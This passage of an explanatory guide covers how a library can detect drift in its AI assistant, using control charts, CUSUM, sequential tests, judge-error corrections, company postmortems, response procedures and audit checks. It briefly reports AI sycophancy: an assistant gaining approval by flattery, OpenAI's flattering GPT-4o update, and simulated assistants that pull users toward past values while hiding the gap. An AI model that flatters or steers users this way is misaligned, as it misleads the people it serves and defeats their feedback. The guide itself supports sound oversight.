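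The change behind the original worry was even smaller, with one-sided answers rising from 300 to 600 of the 3,000 weekly conversations on contested questions. Even if all 300 additional patrons noticed and went from satisfied to dissatisfied, approval in the ratings would fall by less than 0.6 points at the response rates assumed earlier. Detecting that would take about 84,000 ratings in each period, or 92 weeks of votes. The trained raters could detect the change much faster, because asking a more direct question about the right conversations can help far more than collecting more votes. At the error rates that the library measured with planted faults, the share of replies they flag would rise from 12.5% to 20%. By the same formula, they would need to read about 375 replies on contested questions from each period.

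### Control charts and CUSUM

A control chart plots each week's result against a fixed baseline, with limits that show how far chance alone would normally move it. The limits are often set three standard errors from the baseline. For the library, that is about 4.1 points on either side, a range of roughly 74.2% to 82.4%. If approval follows the expected path of the drift exactly, it crosses the lower limit in week 17, after falling 4.25 points.

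The chart is slow because it judges each week separately. Ten slightly low weeks in a row are more suspicious than one, but none of them crosses the limit. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds the deviations up. Each week, staff take the shortfall from the baseline in standard errors, subtract a small allowance, and add the result to a running total that can't fall below zero:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\frac{p_0-p_t}{SE}-k\right)$$

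Here $p_0$ is the baseline, $p_t$ is this week's approval and $k$ is the allowance. The allowance stops ordinary variation from piling up. People usually set it to half the shift they want to catch quickly, so an allowance of 0.5 suits a lasting drop of one standard error. The alarm goes off when the total passes 5. On the expected path of the library's drift, the sums are:

| Week | Fall in points | In standard errors | After the allowance | Running total |
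|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.18 | −0.32 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.37 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.31 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 1.29 | 0.79 | 2.10 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 0.97 | 3.07 |
| 9 | 2.25 | 1.66 | 1.16 | 4.23 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 1.84 | 1.34 | 5.57 |

CUSUM triggers an alarm in week 10, when approval has fallen by 2.5 points. Its total moved away from zero in week 3, so staff can search the record of model and prompt versions starting around that week.

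Actual weekly scores vary by chance around the expected path, so an unlucky week can push the score across the three-standard-error limit early, and a lucky one can delay CUSUM. If we allow for this, CUSUM is slightly more likely than not to have gone off by week 9, and the simple limit by week 12. CUSUM's usual lead is therefore closer to three weeks than to seven.

Both rules also raise false alarms. If nothing has changed and every rating is independent, a CUSUM that detects only falls raises one about every 940 weeks with these settings, and a lower limit at three standard errors raises one about every 740 weeks. The library can use a second CUSUM to detect rises, which also matter because an assistant can gain approval by becoming more flattering.

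These false-alarm rates hold only if the library knows its baseline exactly. If it estimated 78.3% from eight weeks of votes, the estimate has a standard error of about half a percentage point. A baseline that is half a point too high adds a small shortfall every week, which cancels most of the allowance, and false alarms then come about every 80 weeks. Half a year of baseline data would cut the standard error nearly in half.

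### Why the baseline has to stay fixed

Comparing each new version of the assistant only with the one it replaces can miss slow drift. Suppose the vendor updates the model every month, and each update lowers approval by half a point, for a total of six points over a year. The library gets about 4,000 ratings a month, so the standard error of the difference between two months is about 0.9 points. A test at the 5% level would flag each of these updates only about 8% of the time, compared with 5% for an update that had no effect. The library could therefore approve all 12 updates.

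The fall from the original baseline would reach two points after four updates, which would be statistically significant about half the time. By the end of the year, it would be more than six standard errors. Comparing each version with the previous one still helps find which update caused a sudden drop, so the library should make both comparisons. If it deliberately changes the assistant and needs a new baseline, it should continue the old chart alongside the new one, because otherwise each reset will hide the drift up to that point.

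### Looking at the data every week

Suppose the vendor announces an update, and staff want to know whether approval has fallen since. Each Monday, they test all the ratings collected so far at the 5% level, planning to stop when the result is significant. Each additional test is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result. Even if approval hasn't changed, the probability of at least one significant result is about 14% with five equally spaced tests and about 25% with 20.

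A sequential test corrects for these repeated looks. In the simplest kind, staff decide in advance to look five times and require a difference of 2.41 standard errors each time instead of 1.96. This keeps the probability of any false alarm across the five looks at 5%.

Other sequential tests allow any number of looks. One of them keeps a score that compares two explanations of the votes, that approval is still 78.3% and that it has fallen to 76.3%:

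$$L=\left(\frac{0.237}{0.217}\right)^{\text{thumbs-down}}\times\left(\frac{0.763}{0.783}\right)^{\text{thumbs-up}}$$

The score starts at 1. Each thumbs-down multiplies it by about 1.09 and each thumbs-up by about 0.97. If approval hasn't changed, the probability that the score will ever reach 20 is at most 5%, however often staff check it. If approval has dropped to 76.3%, the score reaches 20 after about 2,600 ratings on average, or just under three weeks. This is faster than the comparison of two periods, partly because the test treats the baseline as exactly known and is designed to detect only a fall.

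The score works well when there is a clear starting date, but not as a permanent alarm, because every week without a change pushes it further down. After six months without a change, it would take about six months at the lower approval rate just to get back to 1. CUSUM avoids this by keeping its total at or above zero. The tradeoff is that a CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

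### Testing many groups at once

The library also has to test languages and topics separately. If it runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With twenty equal groups, each is tested at the 0.25% level, which keeps the probability of any false alarm below 5%. But each group then needs nearly twice as many ratings for the same power. Each would get only 46 ratings a week, so even without the correction, detecting a two-point fall in one group would take almost three years of ratings per period.

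A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the average share of alarms that are false. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. The library sorts the 20 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, then 0.75%, and so on up to 5%. It finds the last p-value below its threshold and flags that group and every group before it. If the smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.6% and 3%, and the rest are above 5%, this method flags three groups, while Bonferroni flags one.

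The right test depends on what the library will do after an alarm. If staff will only read some replies from each flagged group, they can accept a few false leads. If the library plans to complain publicly to its vendor, it should use the stricter test or confirm the result with new data. It can also reduce the number of tests by choosing the four or five most important groups in advance and treating any other result as a lead to check.

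### When the usual error is too small

All the calculations so far treat the 920 ratings as independent. They aren't if some patrons rate many conversations, because a person who is hard to please on Monday will probably be hard to please on Thursday. If each patron gives $m$ ratings and the correlation between two ratings from the same patron is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

$$d=1+(m-1)\rho$$

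Suppose the 920 ratings come from 230 patrons who give four each, with a correlation of 0.4. The factor is 2.2, so the ratings are equivalent to about 420 independent ones, and the standard error is 2.0 points instead of 1.36. A control limit meant to be three standard errors away is actually two away, and it would produce a false alarm about once a year instead of once in 740 weeks.

The library could keep one randomly chosen rating per patron each week, but this discards information. It could also resample by patron, using a program that draws 230 patrons at random from the 230, allowing repeats, includes all the ratings of each patron drawn, and recalculates approval. The spread of the results over thousands of repetitions shows the true uncertainty. Kaplan resampled whole questions in the same way, 10,000 times.

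Seasons and news also make weeks differ by more than the formula predicts. If students ask harder questions before their exams and approval drops by 1.5 points for nine weeks, the CUSUM alarm will go off even though the assistant hasn't changed. With two or more years of data, the library can compare each week with the same weeks of earlier years. Until then, staff can mark exams, elections and big local stories on the chart, and run the fixed comparison set when an alarm goes off, because its prompts don't change with the season. They shouldn't delete the affected weeks, since the assistant itself can get worse during an election.

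The library can check for all these problems together by comparing the standard deviation of the weekly scores during the baseline period with the one the formula predicts. If the actual figure is 2.0 points and the formula predicts 1.36, the library should use 2.0 to set its limits. The check needs about half a year of baseline data and won't reveal a seasonal effect that falls outside those months.

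### Variation from the model and from its judges

Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts 20 or 30 times to two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and divided the number of different answers by the number of runs. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each next word. At a temperature of 0, which is supposed to remove the randomness, the ratio was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama, or about seven and three different wordings in 30 runs. At a temperature of 0.7, the ratio was 0.99 for both models, so nearly every run produced a new wording.

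The figures also rose, to 0.57 and 0.27, when Nicholson replaced words in the question with synonyms at a temperature of 0. But she counted any difference in wording, including harmless paraphrases, so the results don't show how often the answers differed in accuracy or fairness. The models are also small and dated. Still, the library can conclude that a changed answer to a repeated prompt is no evidence of an update. It has to use a null test to measure how much its own scores vary.

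Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this variation from a second kind, which comes from the choice of questions. If the library had picked 400 other prompts, the assistant would have got a different score, and repeating the original 400 can't reveal by how much. For the average score on $N$ questions with $K$ answers to each, the two kinds combine as

$$SE^2=\frac{\sigma_{\text{questions}}^2+\sigma_{\text{answers}}^2/K}{N}$$

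More answers per question reduce only the second term.

Comparing two versions question by question, as Kaplan did, reduces the chance variation that comes from the choice of questions. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At around 50% accuracy, two models would have to differ by about 11 points for a significant result if he treated their scores as separate. Pairing the results problem by problem lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many tests and pairs of models, he found that randomness in the answers usually added more variation to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did.

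Wang's rule of thumb is that a paired difference, with one answer per question, has about the same standard error as a single model's score. For a fixed set of 400 prompts with 82% of answers accepted, that standard error is 1.9 points. If one person judged one answer to each prompt, the smallest change the library could reliably detect would be about 5.4 points. To detect a three-point fall, it would need several answers and several judges per prompt. Wang worked mostly with tests that have correct answers, and people who disagree about fairness may add more variation than his rule allows for.

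When language models do the judging, the usual error bars can be far too small. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) corrected standard errors to account for the choice of judge model and prompt wording. In its two applications, on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the real uncertainty was roughly two to three times what a normal report would show.

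If a confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, more data makes it less likely to contain the true value. Suppose the library uses one judge model, and the average scores of different judge models have a standard deviation of about two points. With 400 replies, the sampling error is also two points, and a 95% confidence interval contains the true value about 83% of the time. With 40,000 replies, the sampling error shrinks to 0.2 points but the difference between judges remains, so the interval narrows around that one judge's average score and contains the true value only 15% of the time.

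In Messing's safety example, three judge models rated 141 replies from four assistants. Differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A larger design, with five wordings and eight repetitions, reduced it by only another 5% at 120 times the original cost. If the library can afford more judging, it should add a different judge model before running the same one again.

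This problem is less serious for detecting drift, because an unchanged judge's general strictness cancels out in a comparison of old and new outputs. Messing found that his corrected intervals are too wide for a fixed panel of judges.

### Rare and serious outputs

A rare danger can double in frequency without visibly changing average satisfaction. Suppose one in 10,000 of the library's conversations, or ten a week, includes medical advice that could seriously hurt someone. If that number doubles to 20, average satisfaction falls by at most 0.01 points, which is too little to see on a chart.

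Reading a random sample doesn't help much either. When $n$ random cases contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. So if staff read 400 conversations and find no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 750 conversations a week. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would have to read 30,000 conversations without finding any dangerous advice.

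The library needs to search the conversations most likely to be dangerous. Suppose a program flags the 1,000 conversations a week that look most like requests for medical advice, and these include eight of the ten dangerous ones. Staff who read all 1,000 would find about eight, while a random sample of 400 would usually contain none. They can then chart how many they find each week. The program will miss some cases, so they also need to check whether the share it catches stays the same.

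Counts of rare events vary a lot by chance. If the library normally receives two confirmed reports of dangerous advice a week, it will receive seven or more only about once in 220 weeks, so a week with seven deserves immediate attention. A week with four is weak evidence of a change, because four or more reports will arrive about once in seven weeks by chance. A CUSUM designed for counts can detect a lasting rise from two to four reports a week sooner than a limit on each week's count. The library should respond to individual cases without waiting for this analysis.

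### What a "no change" result leaves possible

"We found no significant change" can mean that the score is stable or that the test was too weak. Suppose approval is 0.3 points lower this period than last. The result isn't significant whether the periods are one week long or eight, but the two cases are very different:

| Length of each period | Ratings in each | 90% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|
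| One week | 920 | A fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 2.9 |
| Eight weeks | 7,360 | A fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 0.8 |

The library can turn each interval into a bound, the smallest range centered on zero that contains it. With one week of data, the score could have changed by up to 3.5 points in either direction, and with eight weeks, by up to 1.4. Kaplan reports his "no drift" results this way. The library uses a 90% interval because the claim consists of two tests at the 5% level, one that the score hasn't fallen by more than the bound and one that it hasn't risen by more.

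A bound becomes useful once the library has decided how large a change it can tolerate, which it should do before seeing the data. If the limit is two points, the eight-week result supports the claim that approval has stayed within it, but the one-week result does not. Kaplan used five points as a reference but acknowledges that he hadn't fixed it before the measurements. His test of harmful requests had 35 questions and could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points, so a report of "no significant change" from such a test would be almost worthless without that figure.

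The bound covers only chance and leaves out nonresponse bias.

### When users noticed before the tests did

Companies rarely publish enough to show how well their monitoring worked, but Anthropic did in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. It found three separate bugs in the systems that run its models.

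The first bug, on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load between servers made this much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The other two bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

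Statistics help explain the early uncertainty. Suppose the library's assistant had the first bug, and approval of the affected replies fell from 78.3% to 40%. If the bug affected 0.8% of replies, overall approval would drop by 0.3 points, far too little for a weekly chart to detect. If it affected 16% of replies for a whole week, overall approval would drop by six points and cross the control limit at once. Follow-up requests also tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got much worse service while others saw nothing unusual, and their contradictory reports looked like random complaints.

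Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on the live service.

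A similar episode followed within seven months. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces complaints about its programming assistant to three product changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the assistant repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Again, the company found the first reports hard to tell from normal variation, and at first it did not reproduce the problems through staff use or evaluations.

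The instruction on length had passed several weeks of internal testing. One test showed a drop of 3% only when Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. Some staff had also been using a different build of the product from the one customers had. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. If an organisation's tests are too weak to detect a problem, it shouldn't treat passing them as proof that users are wrong.

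Complaints can also rise without a single large fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's team for Codex, its programming assistant, investigated growing public complaints in October 2025, although its usage and main product figures showed no immediate sign of a problem. The team found no single cause that would explain a steady decline, but it did find several smaller problems. These included slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug, affecting less than 0.25% of sessions, that could make answers switch language mid-sentence. Users also had more complex set-ups and more sessions long enough for Codex to replace the earlier conversation with a summary, which made it less accurate.

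Codex's team changed its feedback form so that engineers could trace a report to the hardware that produced the answer. This allows a stronger comparison than a chart over time. If one group of servers draws three times as many complaints per thousand sessions as the others in the same week, the season, the news and users' rising expectations are unlikely explanations, because they affect every server. The library could make the same kind of comparison by giving each new version to a random half of its patrons for a few weeks. Both halves would use the assistant over the same period, and any lasting difference beyond chance would come from the version.

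All three accounts come from the companies that ran the services, and each followed complaints that had become too persistent to ignore. None reports how many times complaints rose and engineers found nothing, so we can't use them to estimate how often an alarm from users is false. They do show that users can notice faults that a company's tests miss, and that a company can take weeks to believe them. The library can shorten that delay by deciding in advance what complaint rate will trigger an investigation.

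## Deciding what to do about a confirmed shift

Staff start an investigation when complaints reach an agreed rate, but they also need to know what to do next. In the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, one participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and another asked who could act on a finding. The library should answer both questions before the first alarm, while nobody knows whose work the answers will affect.

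### The order of work after an alarm

Suppose a CUSUM alarm goes off because raters are flagging more of the assistant's replies on contested questions as one-sided. (All the library's figures, deadlines and job titles in this section are invented.) The library has already written down who decides at each step, and how many working days after the alarm they have:

| Step | Who decides | Deadline |
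|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the data | Monitoring lead | Day 2 |
| 2. Repeat the measurement on fresh outputs | Monitoring lead | Day 10 |
| 3. Find the topics and groups affected | Monitoring lead | Day 12 |
| 4. Match the date to the change log | Assistant's manager | Day 12 |
| 5. Read examples | Librarians and affected residents | Day 15 |
| 6. Choose a response | Library director | Day 20 |
| 7. Measure again | Monitoring lead | Day 30, then after three months |
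| 8. Tell those who gave feedback | Library director | Day 40 |

The monitoring lead shouldn't report to the assistant's manager, who has every reason to hope that the alarm is false.

Staff check the data first because a fault there is the easiest explanation to rule out. They look for missing days, duplicate ratings, a new rater, a reworded question or an updated model judge. They find none, so they collect 375 new replies to the stored prompts on contested questions. Raters flag 75 of them (20%), compared with 47 (12.5%) in the baseline. The replies have to be new because alarms tend to occur in weeks when flags are high partly by chance, and recounting the same replies would include that chance excess again.

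Nearly all of the rise comes from housing and planning, where raters flag 40 of 100 replies, up from 13. On all other subjects they flag 35 of 275, up from 34. Staff confirm this with another 100 housing replies, of which raters flag 37.

The change log has two entries from the period of the shift. The library shortened its system prompt on 3 March, and the vendor updated the model on 10 March. The dates are too close together to show which change caused the shift, so staff restore the old system prompt on a test copy and run the housing prompts through the updated model. The flagged share falls to 14%, which suggests that shortening the system prompt caused the shift. If the share had stayed near 40%, staff would have suspected the vendor's update and needed access to the old model to confirm it.

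Librarians then read a mix of flagged and unflagged replies and find that the assistant now relies on the council's documents. The shortened prompt no longer included a sentence telling the assistant to look for objections as well. Some residents near the planned estate also read the replies, because librarians may not notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it.

The director restores the sentence. Staff then repeat the measurement with the whole comparison set, because an instruction meant for housing could change answers about religion or benefits. They also include prompts that nobody used while choosing the repair.

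NIST suggests publishing regular reports on performance, the feedback received and the improvements made (MG-4.2-001). The library posts a notice and writes to patrons who left an address, explaining what people reported, what staff found and what changed. It should do the same when it decides not to act, and give its reasons. NIST also suggests that policies on user feedback include any means of recourse (GV-3.2-004). A resident may have used a one-sided answer to decide whether to object to the estate, so a correction should reach her before the objection period ends. Survey panel members should hear the details only after judging the repaired version, or they will look for the old fault.

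### Thresholds and the authority to stop

NIST suggests setting minimum performance thresholds for approving a release (GV-1.3-002), planning how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007) and regularly reviewing the criteria for switching one off (MG-2.4-004). It leaves the numbers to each organisation. The library chooses these:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The flagged share rises more than 3 points above the baseline | Investigate by the deadlines above |
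| The flagged share rises more than 6 points, or acceptance in any named group falls more than 10 | Release no new version, and repair the fault within 30 working days |
| One confirmed reply could seriously hurt someone | Stop the assistant from answering on that subject the same day |

A threshold also needs a rule for uncertain results. Suppose a new version scores one point below the current one, with a 90% interval from four points lower to two points higher. If the library blocks only versions that are demonstrably worse, it will release this one. If it requires evidence that a version is no more than two points worse, it will wait and collect more ratings. The stricter rule is better for most new releases, because waiting usually does little harm and because, under the lenient rule, a worse version is more likely to pass when the library collects fewer ratings. Waiting is riskier when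 an update closes a security hole, so the director can make an exception in writing.

Stopping the assistant should be easier than restarting it. Any librarian on duty can stop it from answering on one subject and send patrons to the desk, but only the director can restart it, after the monitoring lead has confirmed the repair. The stop lapses after three days unless the director extends it, because losing access to the assistant can also harm patrons, such as someone with a benefits deadline. NIST recommends preparing what to tell people when a system is stopped, including the reasons, alternatives and a contact (MG-2.4-001).

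Reviewers also need some authority to act on doubts that nobody has yet measured. OpenAI launched its flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. The library therefore lets its expert reviewers delay a release for a week while someone tests their suspicion.

### What developers and deployers can do

A developer controls the model's weights, so it can restore the previous version within hours or days, but that also brings back any faults the update had fixed. Retraining can address the cause, though it takes longer. NIST suggests retraining or withdrawing models that perform outside defined limits (MG-3.2-009).

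A deployer such as the library usually has no access to the weights, but it has other options:

- It can keep an older version for as long as the vendor offers one. This buys time to investigate, but the older version may lack recent security repairs.
- It can change its instructions, filters or document collection. This is fast and cheap, but an instruction that hides a fault in ten test prompts may fail on the eleventh.
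- It can send one subject to librarians and leave the rest of the service running.
- It can switch supplier. Before it does, it should run its comparison set on the new model, because a model that is fairer on housing may be worse in Polish.
- It can complain to the vendor, with dates, version names, scores and examples that the vendor can reproduce.

Most of these options depend on the contract. Workshop participants complained that they couldn't see inside other companies' applications and struggled to check new features before vendors released them, Rao and colleagues report. NIST suggests contracts that specify quality standards (GV-6.1-004) and let the buyer evaluate the supplier's processes (GV-6.1-006). The library should also ask for notice of every update, a period of overlap between old and new versions, and a named person who must answer a complaint by a deadline. If a small library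 can't get all of this from a large vendor, it should at least be able to end the contract without paying a penalty, and have a second supplier it has already tested.

### When the outputs stay the same and the community moves

None of these options helps if the assistant hasn't changed. Suppose residents accepted 82% of the stored replies when monitoring began, and three years later they accept 70% of both those replies and new ones. In interviews, many say they used to want the arguments on each side of a contested question but now want one recommendation. The library's principles still require the assistant to present more than one side.

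The library could follow current opinion, because the residents who use and pay for the assistant now have a better claim to it than those who answered a survey three years ago. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) argues that values keep changing with culture and circumstances, so AI systems can't rely on a fixed record of preferences. But it also observes that people often make short-term compromises and return to their values over longer periods, which is a reason not to follow every survey. A majority could also ask for a single recommendation on religion, to the disadvantage of everyone who holds another view.

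Another objection to simply following residents' opinion is that they may want one recommendation because other AI assistants have accustomed them to it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls this kind of effect "performative target shift", meaning that an AI system's actions change the preferences by which people later judge it. If the library followed that opinion, AI products would have helped set the standard for judging AI products.

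The library could instead hold to its written principles. They give raters a stable standard, they protect small groups from shifts in majority opinion, and the assistant can't change them by influencing its users. But a few people wrote them at a particular time, and residents may stop accepting a standard they can't change. Principles that leave more to judgement work better in new circumstances, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, but they are harder for raters to apply consistently.

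Or the library could put the question to the public. Neither its staff nor its vendor has much authority to decide how a town should discuss its disagreements, and residents who meet to discuss the question can examine why their views have changed. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes Gabriel and Keeling's (2025) proposal to align AI with principles that come from a fair process, and objects that this replaces the problem of finding the right values with that of defining a fair process. Somebody still has to choose the participants, write the briefing and decide how large a majority is enough. AI may also have already influenced the participants' views.

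The library should keep its principles for now and hold a public review if opinion shifts far enough. For example, if acceptance of the stored replies falls by more than eight points, the library must hold a review within six months. Adopting a good new norm six months late does limited damage, while following a passing opinion could help to entrench it. This argument fails if the library keeps postponing the review. Meanwhile, a patron who asks for a recommendation can have one, along with the main argument against it.

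### A model of assistants and changing norms

The strongest case against holding a standard fixed comes from Tomašev and colleagues, whose simulated assistants pull people back towards their earlier values. In the simplest version of their July 2026 model, one person has values $V$, the assistant has a record $M$ of those values, and $E$ stands for the values that would serve the person best in present conditions:

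$$\dot V=\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V),\qquad \dot M=\lambda(V-M)$$

The dots mean rates of change. The person learns from the world at rate $w$, while the assistant pulls her towards its record of her with strength $\alpha$. The assistant updates that record at rate $\lambda$, so the record always describes her past. If conditions change at a steady speed $v$, the person ends up behind them by

$$E-V=\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

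The distance between her and the assistant's record settles at $v/\lambda$, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$. At the paper's default rates ($w=0.05$ and $\lambda=0.1$), the formulas give these results:

| Strength of the assistant's pull | Person's lag behind conditions, in time steps | Record's lag behind the person, in time steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.1 (default) | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 10 |

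User feedback can miss this lag, because a person who judges the assistant by its fit with her own values would see the same gap in every row, even though she is six times as far behind in the last row as in the first. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. A flattering assistant makes it worse by hiding the gap that remains. A faster-learning assistant helps, because raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 at the default pull cuts the person's lag from 40 steps to 24.

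The simulations used 1,000 pairs of people and assistants, with values in 60 dimensions and social influence between people. After a sudden change in conditions, the researchers measured how long average wellbeing took to return to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as the pull grew stronger, especially when it was above 0.25 and the assistants learned slowly. In one run with an extreme change, people with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with a pull of 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily.

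In another version, people's values also shape the conditions around them, such as through institutions that respond to public opinion. The assistant's pull then slows the change in conditions too, which the researchers call double stagnation. If institutions follow opinion as fast as people learn, conditions change at half the outside pace with no pull, a third of it with the default pull, and a seventh of it with a pull of 0.5.

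The version closest to the library's case adds a fixed set of values chosen by the developer. Suppose values of +1 and −1 would serve two groups best, and the developer's values are 0. If the developer's values affect the assistant's record as strongly as the user's do, the default pull moves the groups to +0.5 and −0.5, even if the groups never influence each other. Written principles could therefore make communities more alike without anyone intending it.

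When a person falls behind conditions, the researchers propose weakening the pull and making the assistant learn faster. This works in the simulation because the program has access to $E$. Library staff don't know which values would serve their residents best, and the researchers accept that a real system would need a substitute measure.

The paper contains no human data. Its simulated assistants always pull people towards their past, so a stronger pull is bound to slow adaptation, whereas an assistant that told people about new circumstances could speed it up. The model also assumes that conditions always change in the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't distinguish useful change from harmful change, and that anchoring people to earlier values might protect them against harmful changes such as the erosion of human rights. The paper is a good reason to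 schedule reviews of a fixed standard, but the library can't use it to judge whether individual recommendations are an improvement.

### Improvement and cause are separate questions

Feedback can't establish whether a confirmed shift is an improvement. Suppose the share of residents who prefer a single recommendation rises from 40% to 65%. They may have learned from experience that long lists of arguments don't help them, or they may have lost the habit of weighing arguments. The survey figures would be the same in both cases. Asking residents whether the change is for the better wouldn't help much, because they would judge it by the new norm.

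The library could wait to see how the change turns out. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* warns that judgements based on eventual effects are hard to disprove and depend on an unclear time horizon. To inform a public review, the library can still test whether people who get single recommendations know less about the dispute, whether they keep their preference after hearing the best case against it, and whether those on the other side accept the result. Residents would have to decide how much each finding matters.

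Whether AI use caused the change is a factual question that experiments can address. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and a study in which short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. So AI can change people's minds, sometimes for the better, but these experiments don't show that everyday use has changed a whole town's norms.

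To find out, the library could recruit 2,000 residents who don't use the assistant and invite a random half to try it, with help getting started. Suppose six months later 40% of the invited group and 10% of the others use it, and 53% of the invited group and 50% of the others prefer single recommendations. Dividing the 3-point difference in preference by the 30-point difference in use gives an effect of 10 points among people who started because of the invitation. This assumes the invitation affected people's views only through the assistant.

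However, chance alone could produce a difference of about 4.4 points between groups of this size. Detecting a real 3-point difference 80% of the time would take about 4,400 people in each group. Users may also influence their neighbours, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Several towns could share the cost by launching their assistants in a random order and asking residents the same questions throughout. If the norm shifts soon after each launch and not before, the assistant is a likely cause. If it shifts everywhere at once, something else is the cause, perhaps the commercial assistants that residents already use.

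### When a correction for one group is drift for another

"The community" may also move in two directions at once. In the focus group described earlier, members of a mosque objected that the assistant adds a health warning to every answer about fasting in Ramadan. The library tests two alternatives on the same prompts and asks residents which replies they accept:

| | Warning every time | No warning | Warning when health is relevant |
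|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim residents | 58% | 81% | 77% |
| Residents for whom fasting is risky | 84% | 62% | 80% |
| Other residents | 75% | 76% | 76% |

Removing the warnings would raise acceptance among Muslim residents by 23 points and lower it by 22 among people with conditions such as diabetes. The charts would show a repair for Muslim residents and drift beyond the 10-point limit for people with those conditions. If the two groups make up 5% and 10% of residents, the three versions' average scores across the whole town are within two points of one another.

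The library should first check what its principles already settle. The assistant gives no such warning about fasting in Lent, so the current version breaches equal treatment, however many people like it. A doctor or pharmacist should then advise on which patrons need a warning, because votes can't establish a medical risk. The library should also talk to Muslim residents who have diabetes, because they belong to both groups and have the most to lose from a bad answer.

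In the third version, the assistant adds a warning for any kind of fast when the patron mentions an illness, medicine or pregnancy, or asks whether fasting is safe. Each group's acceptance rate for this version is only four points lower than for its favourite. By testing the versions with all the affected groups before the release, the library avoids removing the warnings after one complaint and restoring them after the next.

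Some conflicts have no such compromise. An answer about evolution either presents creationism as a rival explanation or it doesn't, and one group will be unhappy either way. The library should decide by its principles rather than by which group is larger. It should publish its reasons, state which group accepts the replies less often and by how much, and set a date for review. It should also keep that group's original baseline.

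### Ten checks for someone else's programme

An organisation's own account of its monitoring is weak evidence that the monitoring works. Rao and colleagues record that one workshop participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. NIST suggests independent evaluations in proportion to the risk (GV-3.2-001). Without repeating the measurements, an outsider can learn a lot by asking for dated records and following one past alarm from start to finish. A programme that fails the fourth or fifth check below can't support a claim that outputs have or haven't drifted, whatever else it does well.

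| Check | Evidence to ask for | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The standard names its values and its community | Dated principles, with every revision | "Community values" without a definition |
| 2. The questions measure what their names suggest | Trials with people from each group, and results on planted faults | One question about satisfaction stands for fairness |
| 3. The respondents resemble the people in the claim | Recruitment method and response rates by group | A large number of ratings and no response rate |
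| 4. Staff can tell a change in outputs from a change in judges | Blind ratings of old and new outputs from the same round | Only a chart of average scores |
| 5. The programme can detect the change it is looking for | A null test, the smallest detectable change and a test with known faults | "No significant change" without a bound |
| 6. Small groups remain visible | Separate results, with numbers of respondents and margins of error | One average for everyone |
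| 7. Monitoring stays separate from training and tuning | Contract terms and a list of the data the vendor receives | The vendor trains on the scores that customers use to judge it |
| 8. Someone can stop a release | Thresholds that predate the results, a named person and a record of a real or rehearsed stop | The product manager alone decides |
| 9. Alarms lead to repairs that work | The complete file on one alarm, including the measurement after the repair | Staff close alarms without measuring again |
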